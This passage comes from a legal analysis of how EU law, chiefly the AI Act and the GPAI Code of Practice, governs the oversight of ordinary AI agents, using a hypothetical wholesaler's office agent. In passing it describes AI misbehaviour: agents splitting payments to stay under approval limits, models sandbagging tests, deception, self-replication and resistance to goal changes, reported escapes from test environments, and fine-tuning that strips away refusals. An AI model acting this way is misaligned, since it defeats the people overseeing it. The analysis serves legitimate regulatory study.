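| Every tool call | 3,000 | 20 seconds | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Every call that changes something | 400 | 20 seconds | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Payments above €1,000 | 6 | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |

Full review would take almost 17 hours of work a day, so the wholesaler would need more than two full-time employees, which would defeat the purpose of buying the agent. If the agent worked only eight hours a day, a new request would arrive every 9.6 seconds on average, and a single reviewer would fall behind almost immediately.

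Twenty seconds is also too short to check an invoice properly. A clerk with six payments to approve can compare each one with the original order and ring the supplier if the bank details have changed. The lightest of the three arrangements might therefore catch more large forged invoices than the heaviest, depending on how carefully people approve requests in practice. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that having people check everything an agent does formally complies with Article 14 but undermines its purpose. It argues that human oversight is meaningful only if the mechanism for deciding when to involve a person is well calibrated.

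A €1,000 limit is not very well calibrated on its own. It lets 34 payments a day, worth up to €34,000, go through without review, and a fraudster who learns of it can send an invoice for €950. It also wouldn't stop the agent from ordering a lorry-load of goods because of the misread quantity, since the agent places that order before there is any payment to approve. The wholesaler would also need limits on order sizes, new payees and total daily spending. People would have to set these before the agent starts work, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that such oversight is compatible with Article 14's requirement of effectiveness.

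Article 14 does not specify which arrangement to choose. An agent that nobody could stop or overrule would clearly fail to meet its requirements, but a provider could probably defend any of the three arrangements in the table for some agents.

### What extending Article 14 would achieve

If the legislature applied Article 14 to every agent and changed nothing else in it, the software firm would have to sell the office agent with a way for staff to see what it is doing, overrule it and stop it safely. This would help customers, who can cut off an agent's access to their accounts but cannot easily build these controls into another company's software. It need not be very expensive for simple products, because the measures have to be commensurate with the risks, and an agent that only reads a calendar would need very little.

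But nobody would have to use the controls. Article 14 binds the provider, so the wholesaler could leave the agent running all weekend with no one there to stop it. To place a duty on the wholesaler, the legislature would have to extend both Article 26 and the rule in Article 13 that puts the oversight measures into the instructions. Even then, the amount of supervision would depend largely on what the software firm chose to write in them.

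The extension would also do little about ordinary commercial mistakes, because Article 14 concerns health, safety and fundamental rights. It would cover an agent that leaks customer records, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but an agent that orders an unwanted lorry-load of goods only costs the wholesaler money. A lawyer could try to argue that this loss falls under the right to property, but the software firm would have a good argument that an agent that only buys stock poses hardly any of the risks Article 14 addresses, and so needs hardly any oversight.

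## What model providers must do about loss of control

The oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply to the office agent, but the company that developed its underlying model may have its own duties. If the model carries systemic risk, its provider must assess the risk that people lose control of it and keep that risk acceptable. These duties apply whatever field the agent works in, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. But they concern the model in general and cover very little of what one agent does with one wholesaler's bank account.

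### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

A general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 adds a presumption that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate this figure before the main training run starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, for instance by submitting benchmark results, but it bears the burden of proof and keeps its duties while the Commission decides. It cannot escape those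 duties by arguing that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII. According to the Commission's *Recital 111* page, these include a model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". In its answer on agents, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. So autonomy can help determine whether a model carries systemic risk, even though it plays no part in deciding whether an agent built on that model is high-risk. This could matter for a fairly small model that runs agents very well. But designation binds the company that developed the model, and a firm that builds an agent on it gains no new duties, however independently the agent works.

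The number of models in this class may change. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models wrote in 2025 that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the frontier, if necessary by updating the threshold. If the Commission raises the threshold, some models that now power agents will drop out of the class. A software firm can already take its office agent out of this layer of regulation by switching to a smaller, cheaper model, which may be good enough for tasks such as paying invoices.

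### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. None of these duties concerns control over the model's behaviour.

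For models with systemic risk, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

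Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Article 55 does not mention loss of control by name. The details come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025. Providers that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

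### Loss of control as a risk every signatory must assess

Appendix 1.4 of the Code requires signatories to treat four risks as systemic: loss of control, harmful manipulation, large-scale cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. Signatories decide for themselves whether other risks are systemic. The Code lists deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking among the possible causes of loss of control.

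Signatories must also consider the sources of such risks. Appendix 1.3 lists potential sources, several of which are also traits that make a model useful in an agent. The right-hand column below applies them to the wholesaler.

| Place in the Code | Wording | What it could mean for an office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 5 | "capabilities to operate autonomously" | Handling a weekend's orders without instructions |
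| Appendix 1.3.1, point 7 | "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" | Planning purchases for the whole season |
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 9 | "capabilities to evade human oversight" | Splitting a payment to stay below an approval limit |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 1 | "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" | A connection to the bank and the customer database |
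| Appendix 1.3.3, point 4 | "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)" | Whether a clerk approves large payments |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 12 | "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems" | Haggling with a supplier's agent |

Point 4 comes closest to addressing human oversight. It means that a model provider should consider how closely people are likely to supervise its model, but it does not require the provider or anyone else to provide that supervision.

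### Testing and deciding whether to proceed

A model that only answers questions in a test may behave differently once it has a mailbox and a password. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires signatories to "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)" when they test. Scaffolding is the software around the model. The expected context includes systems that the provider plans or considers for the model, as well as systems that already use similar models, if the provider knows of them and cannot rule out the same use. Measure 3.2 adds open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. Testers must also minimise the risk that a model deceives them, for instance by deliberately performing badly.

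Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that for agents, this could involve a provider giving an agent a long task, such as managing customer requests, and watching whether it starts to take unintended actions as conditions change. They consider the Code's approach comparatively comprehensive, but doubt that any test could have anticipated the tricks customers used on Anthropic's vending machine.

Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. A signatory can skip this step if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator.

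The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For loss of control, Measure 4.1 requires the provider to define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and to leave a safety margin. Under Measure 4.2, signatories will proceed with developing, selling or using a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market.

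This is the most powerful provision in the chapter, because withdrawing a model would stop every agent that depends on it. But the provider both defines the tiers and applies them, and the Code does not set the point at which a model becomes too hard to control. The AI Office receives the provider's framework and its report on each model, and can challenge the provider's reasoning.

### Safeguards and monitoring after release

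Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safeguards and gives eight examples. Only point 7 mentions agents. It lists "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, specialised communication protocols, or tools for monitoring incidents. Other examples could also help, including filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and tools that other companies can use to reduce the model's risks. A provider might, for example, give software firms a ready-made approval step for payments. Since these are only examples, a provider that offers no such step has not necessarily broken the Code.

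Gardhouse and colleagues argue that safeguards of this sort work better against a single harmful request than against an agent that slowly drifts into a bad strategy. That seems right for simple filters. If the office agent favours one supplier a little more each week, each order may look fine on its own. The Code also lists efforts to make a model's written reasoning more transparent, which might reveal such a drift. But Gardhouse and colleagues cite evidence that a model's explanations do not always reflect the reasoning that shaped its behaviour.

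Under Measure 3.5, signatories continue monitoring a model after release to learn whether its systemic risk is still acceptable and whether the report to the AI Office needs updating. The suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties (payments to people who find faults), searches of public forums, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. A signatory that provides or deploys systems containing its own model must also monitor the model as part of those systems.

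This requires much less than runtime oversight, in which someone watches an agent at work and can stop or correct it. A provider could study a sample of logs once a month and learn a good deal about how its model behaves without ever being able to stop a particular payment. The information may help the provider improve the model or its safeguards later, but only after the wholesaler's money has gone.

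Similarly, Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update its report if the justification for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because the model has gained "access to additional tools". For its most capable models, the provider must in any case update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. These rules are sensible for keeping a regulator informed about a model, but they operate on a scale of months, while the office agent makes 3,000 tool calls a day.

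### Why a wiped customer database is not a systemic risk

Suppose the office agent misunderstands an instruction to tidy up old records and deletes the wholesaler's entire customer database. This is a disaster for the wholesaler, but it probably has none of the three essential characteristics of a systemic risk in Appendix 1.2.1 of the Code. The risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because a much weaker model could have done the same thing. The loss of one database does not significantly affect the EU market, and the harm does not spread through the value chain.

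The answer would be less certain if a model update caused agents at 20,000 companies to delete the companies' records on the same morning. The damage would certainly affect the market and spread at scale. The provider could still object that deleting records takes no special capability, but that argument would not be very persuasive if the deletions happened because companies trusted a highly capable model to work alone.

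The single deletion is also not a loss of control in the Code's sense, as long as people can still stop and redirect the model. If the model had hidden the deletion or resisted being stopped, that behaviour would be evidence about the model itself. Its provider would have to consider that evidence when assessing loss of control, but would not have to restore the database.

Incident reporting is a partial exception to the focus on large-scale harm. Measure 9.3 sets these deadlines for an initial report to the AI Office, counted from when the provider learns of its model's involvement:

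| Result of the incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A single death is enough to make an incident reportable, and serious harm to one company's property may be enough too. If the deleted records contained personal data, the loss might also breach data protection rules. The wholesaler's case could therefore be reportable, although the provider could argue that the Code requires signatories to read every measure in light of systemic risk. The duty to report also depends on the provider hearing about the incident. The provider must tell builders and users about any direct reporting channels, but the Code cannot oblige the wholesaler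 to use them, and even a prompt report would come after the records were deleted.

### What the model provider does not see

According to its recitals, the Code's chapter applies to model providers "and not AI systems". Signatories should consider the software around a model only as far as it is "reasonably foreseeable". Under Measure 10.1, they must document how the model is integrated into systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

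The office agent's model provider may know a lot about the agent and still lack the facts that matter. Each request that reaches its servers normally includes a description of the available tools, so in principle the provider can see that the agent can make payments. But it cannot see whether the bank has set a daily limit, the database has a backup, or a clerk must approve each transfer. Its contract with the software firm may also restrict how long it can keep the requests or how it can use them.

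*Trustworthy agents*, by the model provider Anthropic, makes a similar point. It says that an agent's behaviour depends on four layers: the model, the surrounding software, the tools and the environment. Even a well-trained model can be exploited through "an overly permissive tool". Anthropic sells models, so it has an interest in spreading responsibility across the other layers, but its description is accurate. Gardhouse and colleagues, who have no such interest, also conclude that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that depend on a particular set of tools and permissions. They still think some problems should be dealt with at the model level. For example, stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable than asking every builder to filter its output.

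If the model provider cannot see the agent, it could at least tell the builder about the model's weaknesses. Article 53 requires it to give builders enough information for a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, whether or not the resulting agent is high-risk. In the European Commission's summary, this covers:

- intended tasks and acceptable use policies
- architecture, parameters, and the types and formats of input and output
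- instructions for integration, including necessary infrastructure and tools
- the type and origin of training, testing and validation data, and how the provider selected it

Most of the information that providers must give builders helps engineers connect a model, but little of it helps someone decide whether the model can safely be given a bank password. Gardhouse and colleagues say the duty is underspecified, since a provider might state that its model performs well across many tasks and add a few general caveats. A builder that wants more detail has few formal ways to demand it.

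A customer that turns the office agent into a high-risk system can have a clearer right to information than the software firm does. The amended Article 25 can require the software firm to tell that customer about the agent's known failure modes, but Article 53 does not as explicitly require the model provider to tell the software firm about the model's known failure modes. A wholesaler that uses the agent only as intended is in a weaker position than either, because Article 53 gives deployers no right to any of this documentation.

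### The same duties in four kinds of agent

How much these duties achieve depends partly on how the model reaches the user.

#### A laboratory that sells its own agent

The Code has the most effect when one company develops the model and sells the finished agent. The European Commission says that putting a model into one's own product counts as placing the model on the market, so the model duties apply in addition to any duties for systems. The company must test the model with the tools it plans to offer and monitor the model inside its own agent. It also designs the approval screens and often runs the agent on its own servers, so it could watch the agent closely. But the duty to monitor still covers only systemic risk, so if the wholesaler bought its office agent from such a company, the company would not have to notice that the agent had ordered a lorry-load of the wrong goods.

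It is less clear how far the duties extend to agents that a laboratory is only testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in summer 2026, when an OpenAI agent left its test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act.

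The Commission has a reasonable answer to the lawyers' argument when the company later releases the model. Under its guidelines, a model's life begins with the main training run, and providers must assess and mitigate risk throughout that life. The lawyers' argument is stronger when the company never releases the model, unless it uses the model in internal processes that are essential to its products or services. The guidelines also count that use as placing the model on the market.

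#### An independent builder that uses an API

In the office agent's case, the software firm has only the duties that apply to systems under the European Commission's guidelines. The model provider can filter requests, limit access or cut off an account that appears dangerous, while the software firm can require approval for every payment. The Code directs the model provider to use its powers against systemic risks, but neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires the software firm to do anything.

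#### An open-weight model on the user's machine

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run it without further contact with its developer. If the model carries systemic risk, its provider has the full set of duties even if the licence is free and open-source. After the download, however, the provider cannot filter requests, read logs or switch the model off. It can still watch public forums, collect reports and publish a better version, though users don't have to install it.

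Once a model's weights are public, the right to "withdraw, or recall the model" in Measure 4.2 is of little practical use, so almost everything depends on what the provider does before release. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that take account of "the model's release and distribution strategy" and withstand attempts to remove them by further training. One example it gives is withholding the weights at first.

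The provider of a free and open-source model below the systemic-risk class has hardly any duties. It needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, but Article 53 does not require it to give builders any documentation. A builder could therefore sell an office agent with no information from the model's developer beyond what is already public.

Under the guidelines, a firm also counts as a model's provider if it puts the model into a product for the EU market even though the non-EU company that supplied the model clearly excluded its use in the Union. A small software firm that ignores such an exclusion in a licence could therefore have the same duties as a frontier laboratory.

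#### A fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a modest amount of specialised data. The software firm might fine-tune a model on a few thousand purchasing records to teach it how wholesalers order stock. The European Commission treats the firm as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is fine-tuning that uses a third as much computation as training the original model did.

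Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. The firm would become a model provider if its own training used more than a third of that, or 2 × 10^25. A large fine-tuning run of 10^22 operations would be 2,000 times too small. If the firm did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk would be a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and the run would still be more than 300 times too small. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the test and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

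The rule protects small firms from unreasonable burdens, but the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. The Code treats fine-tuning attacks as a threat to a model's safeguards. A firm could remove a model's tendency to refuse or to ask for confirmation using far less than a third of the computation that originally trained it, and so make its agent much harder to control without reaching the threshold.

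A modification below the threshold might still fall under the broader wording, because the threshold is only "an indicative criterion" and a modification of any size can significantly change systemic risk. The European Commission's FAQ seems to leave less room for this, since it says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines are fuller and more careful, so they are probably more reliable, but it would be understandable if a small firm relied on the simpler FAQ.

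A firm that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to become the provider of the modified version must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. A firm that fine-tunes through the original provider's API may not count as the modifier. Under the guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor, and the original provider usually keeps the weights in that case.

### Questions the Code leaves open

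In May 2026, Gardhouse and Oueslati identified three questions about agents that they thought the AI Office should answer. The first is what exactly a provider must do to assess the "foreseeable" integration of its model into agents. The second is what a compliant plan for reducing loss-of-control risk looks like for an agent. The third is how providers should deal with harm that arises only when several agents interact.

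The question about foreseeable integration matters most for an ordinary office agent. A model provider surely has to foresee that customers will connect its model to e-mail and payment systems, because thousands of them already do. Whether the provider must also test the model with a badly written approval step, a database without backups, or fifty tools at once is much less clear. Requiring such tests would make model testing more useful to builders, but it would be expensive, and the tests could never cover every combination.

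On loss of control, the Code requires providers to define tiers and apply appropriate safeguards, but it does not specify which safeguards suit a model that works unsupervised for days. One provider might insist on a reliable way to interrupt the model during long tasks, while another might rely on training it to accept correction, and both could call their approach appropriate. There was a reason to leave this open, since a method fixed in July 2025 could easily be out of date by now. However, it means a builder cannot tell from a provider's signature what protection its agent has inherited.

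As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not seem to have answered any of the three questions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, covers Commitment 8, the part of the Code about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Clear responsibilities may help a provider act on a warning about an agent, but they do not specify what it must test or which safeguards are enough. The Commission has also sought outside technical help in evaluating the safety and security of agents, which may eventually lead to more specific guidance.

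Enforcement may provide some answers sooner. The AI Office made its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", Euronews reported. If the Office eventually explains what monitoring it considers adequate, model providers will have a better idea of how closely they must monitor the use of their models. The software firm and the wholesaler would still have no duty under these rules to monitor what their own agent does.

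## Other legal duties that reach non-high-risk agents

An agent outside the high-risk categories is still subject to other parts of the AI Act and to law on data protection, cybersecurity, product safety, sales and contracts, which applies to an agent much as it does to other software. Unlike the model provider's duties, these rules bind the software firm and the wholesaler directly. A few require precautions while the agent is running, but most only determine who pays after something has gone wrong.

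### What the AI Act still requires

The bans in Article 5 apply to every AI system, whatever its risk class, and bind those who use a system as well as those who sell it. Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office considers two of them "particularly relevant" to agents and thinks they may require safeguards in an agent's design. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, and the other covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply to techniques that distort someone's behaviour, even if nobody intended that effect. A sales agent that learns by trial and error to frighten pensioners into buying more could therefore put its deployer in breach. Article 5 does not require anyone to monitor for this, but a deployer that never does so is taking a considerable risk.

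The newest bans come closer to a continuing duty. Since 2 December 2026, they have covered AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider can breach them even if it never intended such output. It is enough that the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and that the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct "observed or reported misuse". The suggested safeguards include abuse detection. The bans matter for a general assistant that can edit photographs, but hardly at all for an agent that orders stock.

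Article 50, on transparency, requires the software firm to design the office agent so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. In July, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explained how this applies to agents. An agent that manages correspondence, makes purchases or negotiates contracts should disclose that it is artificial and name the person it is acting for. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether the agent will interact with people, it should build the agent to disclose that it is artificial wherever such contact is reasonably likely, including when the agent writes to a company's representative. The rule does not cover exchanges between machines if no person is meant to see the output.

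The guidelines are not binding, and the requirement to name the principal goes further than the wording of Article 50(1), which only requires that people know they are interacting with AI. The requirement is sensible because a supplier needs to know whose order it has received, but a court might not read Article 50(1) as requiring it.

Article 50 also gives the wholesaler a small incentive to have people check messages. If a clerk properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it as the main contact, the European Commission does not treat the exchange as direct interaction with AI, so the wholesaler does not need to give notice. It is not enough that a clerk could step in. The agent should also identify itself to the people instructing it at key steps, such as authorisation, so that the clerk knows the request for approval comes from an AI system. This does not require the firm to create an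 approval step.

Article 50(2) separately requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, with an exception for standard editing. This duty began to apply on 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August (European Commission, 2026). All of the transparency duties also apply to open-source systems.

The last general duty is in the amended Article 4, which requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The original article required them to ensure a sufficient level of it as far as they could. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), they no longer have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. The wholesaler might comply by giving its purchasing clerks a short course on forged invoices and how agents misread quantities. The course could well prevent a loss, but the clerks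 would not have to check the agent's work afterwards.

Article 95 encourages providers to adopt voluntary codes of conduct that apply some or all of the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, to other systems. The software firm could join such a code and promise to follow Article 14, but it has no duty to do so.

### Powers to act against a dangerous agent

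Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority can evaluate any AI system that it has sufficient reason to think presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act, it must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. These powers have applied since August 2026.

Few of the Act's rules apply to an agent outside the high-risk categories, so it can be dangerous without breaking any of them. Article 82 deals with dangerous systems that comply with the Act, but its wording covers only high-risk ones. An authority could therefore use Article 79 to make the software firm fix an agent that hides that it is artificial, but would have more trouble with one that discloses this and then gives dangerous advice about storing chemicals.

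Other product law fills part of this gap. The EU's general market surveillance regulation, which the AI Act applies to AI systems, allows authorities to act against a product liable to compromise its users' health or safety, even if it breaks no specific rule. The General Product Safety Regulation, which a recital of the AI Act describes as a safety net for products that are not high-risk, requires consumer products to be safe. It also requires manufacturers to investigate complaints and report accidents. It would cover an agent in a household robot, but it is less certain that agent software sold on its own counts as a product. The office agent is probably not covered in any case, because the software firm sells it only to businesses.

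None of these powers helps with purely commercial damage. For example, an authority would have no reason to investigate an agent that keeps ordering too much stock.

### Nine kinds of agent and the laws they trigger

Which other laws apply depends on what the agent does. Nannini and colleagues divide agents into nine categories and list the laws that each category's actions may trigger. They say that most agents share the same basic design, and that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes, and the people whose rights those actions affect. The table adapts their mapping.

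| Kind of agent | Typical actions | Laws that may apply | What makes it high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, processes refunds | Article 50, data protection; platform law if it works on a platform | A role in credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Ranks candidates, drafts rejections | Data protection, especially on automated decisions | Its ordinary work |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Article 50; Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into digital products | None listed |
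| Finance | Checks invoices, triggers payments | Data protection; investment law if it gives investment advice | Judging creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | Contacts leads, runs advertisements | Article 50, data protection, ePrivacy rules; platform law if it publishes on platforms | None listed |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Article 50, copyright; the Data Act if it uses data from connected products | Feeding its results into high-risk decisions |
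| IT operations | Restarts services, installs patches | Cyber Resilience Act for digital products; NIS2 for essential entities | Managing critical infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses | Medical device law, rules on health data | Being a medical device |
| Personal assistant | Handles e-mail, books travel | Article 50, data protection; Cyber Resilience Act for smart-home assistants | None listed |

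The office agent fits at least three rows because it handles refunds, invoices and e-mail. Ordering stock has no row of its own, so a firm that looked only for its product's category would miss a large part of what the agent does. The same paper advises providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons.

The mapping dates from April 2026, before the Commission's final guidelines on Article 50. Its finance row does not mention Article 50, but the guidelines now clearly cover an agent that writes to a supplier about a disputed invoice. The mapping also identifies which laws apply, but not whether any of them requires supervision. That depends on the action, and the answer is quite different for each of four things the office agent might do.

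### A refund

Suppose the wholesaler also runs a web shop, and a private customer asks to return a coffee machine bought a week ago. EU consumer law gives buyers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. The office agent misreads the shop's policy and replies that the customer has no right to a refund.

The wholesaler still owes the refund. The agent's reply may also be a misleading commercial practice, and the wholesaler, as the trader, is responsible for it. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the Court of Justice held that giving wrong information to a single consumer can be a misleading practice, even if the trader did not intend to mislead. Blaming the software is unlikely to help the wholesaler. Air Canada made roughly this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after its chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about a discounted fare. A Canadian tribunal rejected the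 suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay.

Consumer law makes the wholesaler responsible for what the agent tells customers, but does not require anyone to read the messages before they go out.

Data protection law comes closer to requiring human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a refund that the customer is legally owed probably qualifies, though this is uncertain for a dispute over €8. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. Where the wholesaler relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, state their view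 and contest the decision.

The wholesaler could avoid Article 22 by having a clerk make the decision, but European data protection authorities say that the clerk needs the authority and competence to change the result. In its *SCHUFA* judgment (2023), the Court of Justice held that an automated credit score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If the clerk approves whatever the agent proposes, the decision is probably still automated.

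Article 22 is therefore the closest thing to a general human oversight rule for ordinary agents, but it is narrow. It covers decisions about individuals, so it does not apply to orders for stock or payments to companies. The human intervention it guarantees can also come after the decision, when the customer complains.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a separate package on data rules. Its version would make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early Council text appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance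 on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations could begin only once Parliament had settled its own position. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

### A wrong order

The agent then makes a more expensive mistake when it misreads a delivery note and orders 1,000 crates of tomatoes instead of the 100 it needs. The supplier accepts the order and loads the lorry.

Whether this order binds the wholesaler depends mostly on national contract law, because the EU has no general law of contract. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be a party to the contract, and it is not an "agent" in the traditional legal sense of a representative. Courts generally attribute an automated message to the person or company that uses the system. In a 2012 case about an airline's booking system, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the meaning of such a message depends on how a human recipient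 would reasonably understand it, not on how the computer processed it. The supplier would understand the agent's message as an order for 1,000 crates, so the wholesaler probably has a contract for that many.

The buyer may be able to escape the contract by pleading mistake. In 2005 the same German court let a seller out of a contract after faulty software had changed the price of a laptop from €2,650 to €245. The seller had entered the right price, so the message did not express what the seller meant. The tomato order might be similar if the purchasing manager had typed "100". But if the agent had chosen 1,000 crates after studying last year's sales, the error would look more like bad judgement, and German law does not normally release a business from a contract for misjudging the market. Even a buyer who successfully pleads mistake may have to compensate the supplier for costs incurred in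 relying on the order.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law published a Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which countries can choose to adopt. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An optional provision protects that person from an action they did not expect if the other party knew, or should have known, this. For example, a supplier that had sold the wholesaler 100 crates every week for three years might have to call before sending 1,000.

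If the contract stands, the wholesaler can try to recover its loss from the software firm. Whether it succeeds depends mainly on their contract, which may well cap the firm's liability at a few months' fees. The software firm would face similar terms if it tried to claim from the model provider. Contract law imposes no general duty to supervise the agent, but the parties can create one, for instance by agreeing that a person will confirm every order above €5,000. A large customer might insist on this, while a small wholesaler will more often accept the software firm's standard terms.

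### A leaked file

The third mistake involves personal data. A supplier asks for a product list, and the agent attaches a file with the names, addresses and order histories of 6,000 customers.

Under the GDPR, the wholesaler is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how the data is used. The software firm is probably a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf, and the model provider may be a processor further down the chain. Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, given the state of the art and the cost. Where appropriate, they must also regularly test whether those measures work.

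Article 32 can require someone to supervise software in a particular case, though it does not say so expressly. A data protection authority could decide that an agent with access to 6,000 customer records should not be able to send attachments outside the company unless a filter or a person checks them first. The leak alone does not prove that the wholesaler's security was inadequate, but the Court of Justice held in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. A wholesaler that never considered what the agent could send would find this difficult.

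Limiting an agent's permissions is probably the cheapest precaution. Nannini and colleagues point out that the draft cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI systems gives the example of an e-mail agent that needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. They also want these limits enforced outside the model, so that the model cannot bypass them. The standard would not bind the provider of an office agent, but an authority could use it as evidence of the state of the art. The wholesaler's agent needs to send e-mail, so it would need a finer limit, such as a list of folders from which it may attach files.

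The wholesaler may also need to carry out a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 before using the agent. This is required if the processing is likely to create a high risk for individuals, particularly when it uses new technology. An agent that reads every message in a company mailbox could plausibly meet this condition. The wholesaler must review the assessment if the risk changes, for example when it connects the agent to the customer database. The assessment should set out measures against the risks, which could include supervision.

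The wholesaler must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put the people concerned at risk. If the risk to them is high, the wholesaler must also tell the customers. Customers can claim compensation for the harm they suffer. If the file had contained only confidential prices for companies, with no personal data, none of these GDPR rules would apply.

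Two cybersecurity laws may add duties. The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", including software. It applies to the office agent if the wholesaler installs it on its computers. In that case, the software firm has had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026 and will have to meet security requirements from 11 December 2027. The product must, for example, be able to record and monitor relevant internal activity, such as access to data or changes to it, and must let users opt out of this. An agent that customers use only through a website is probably outside this law, even if it does the same work.

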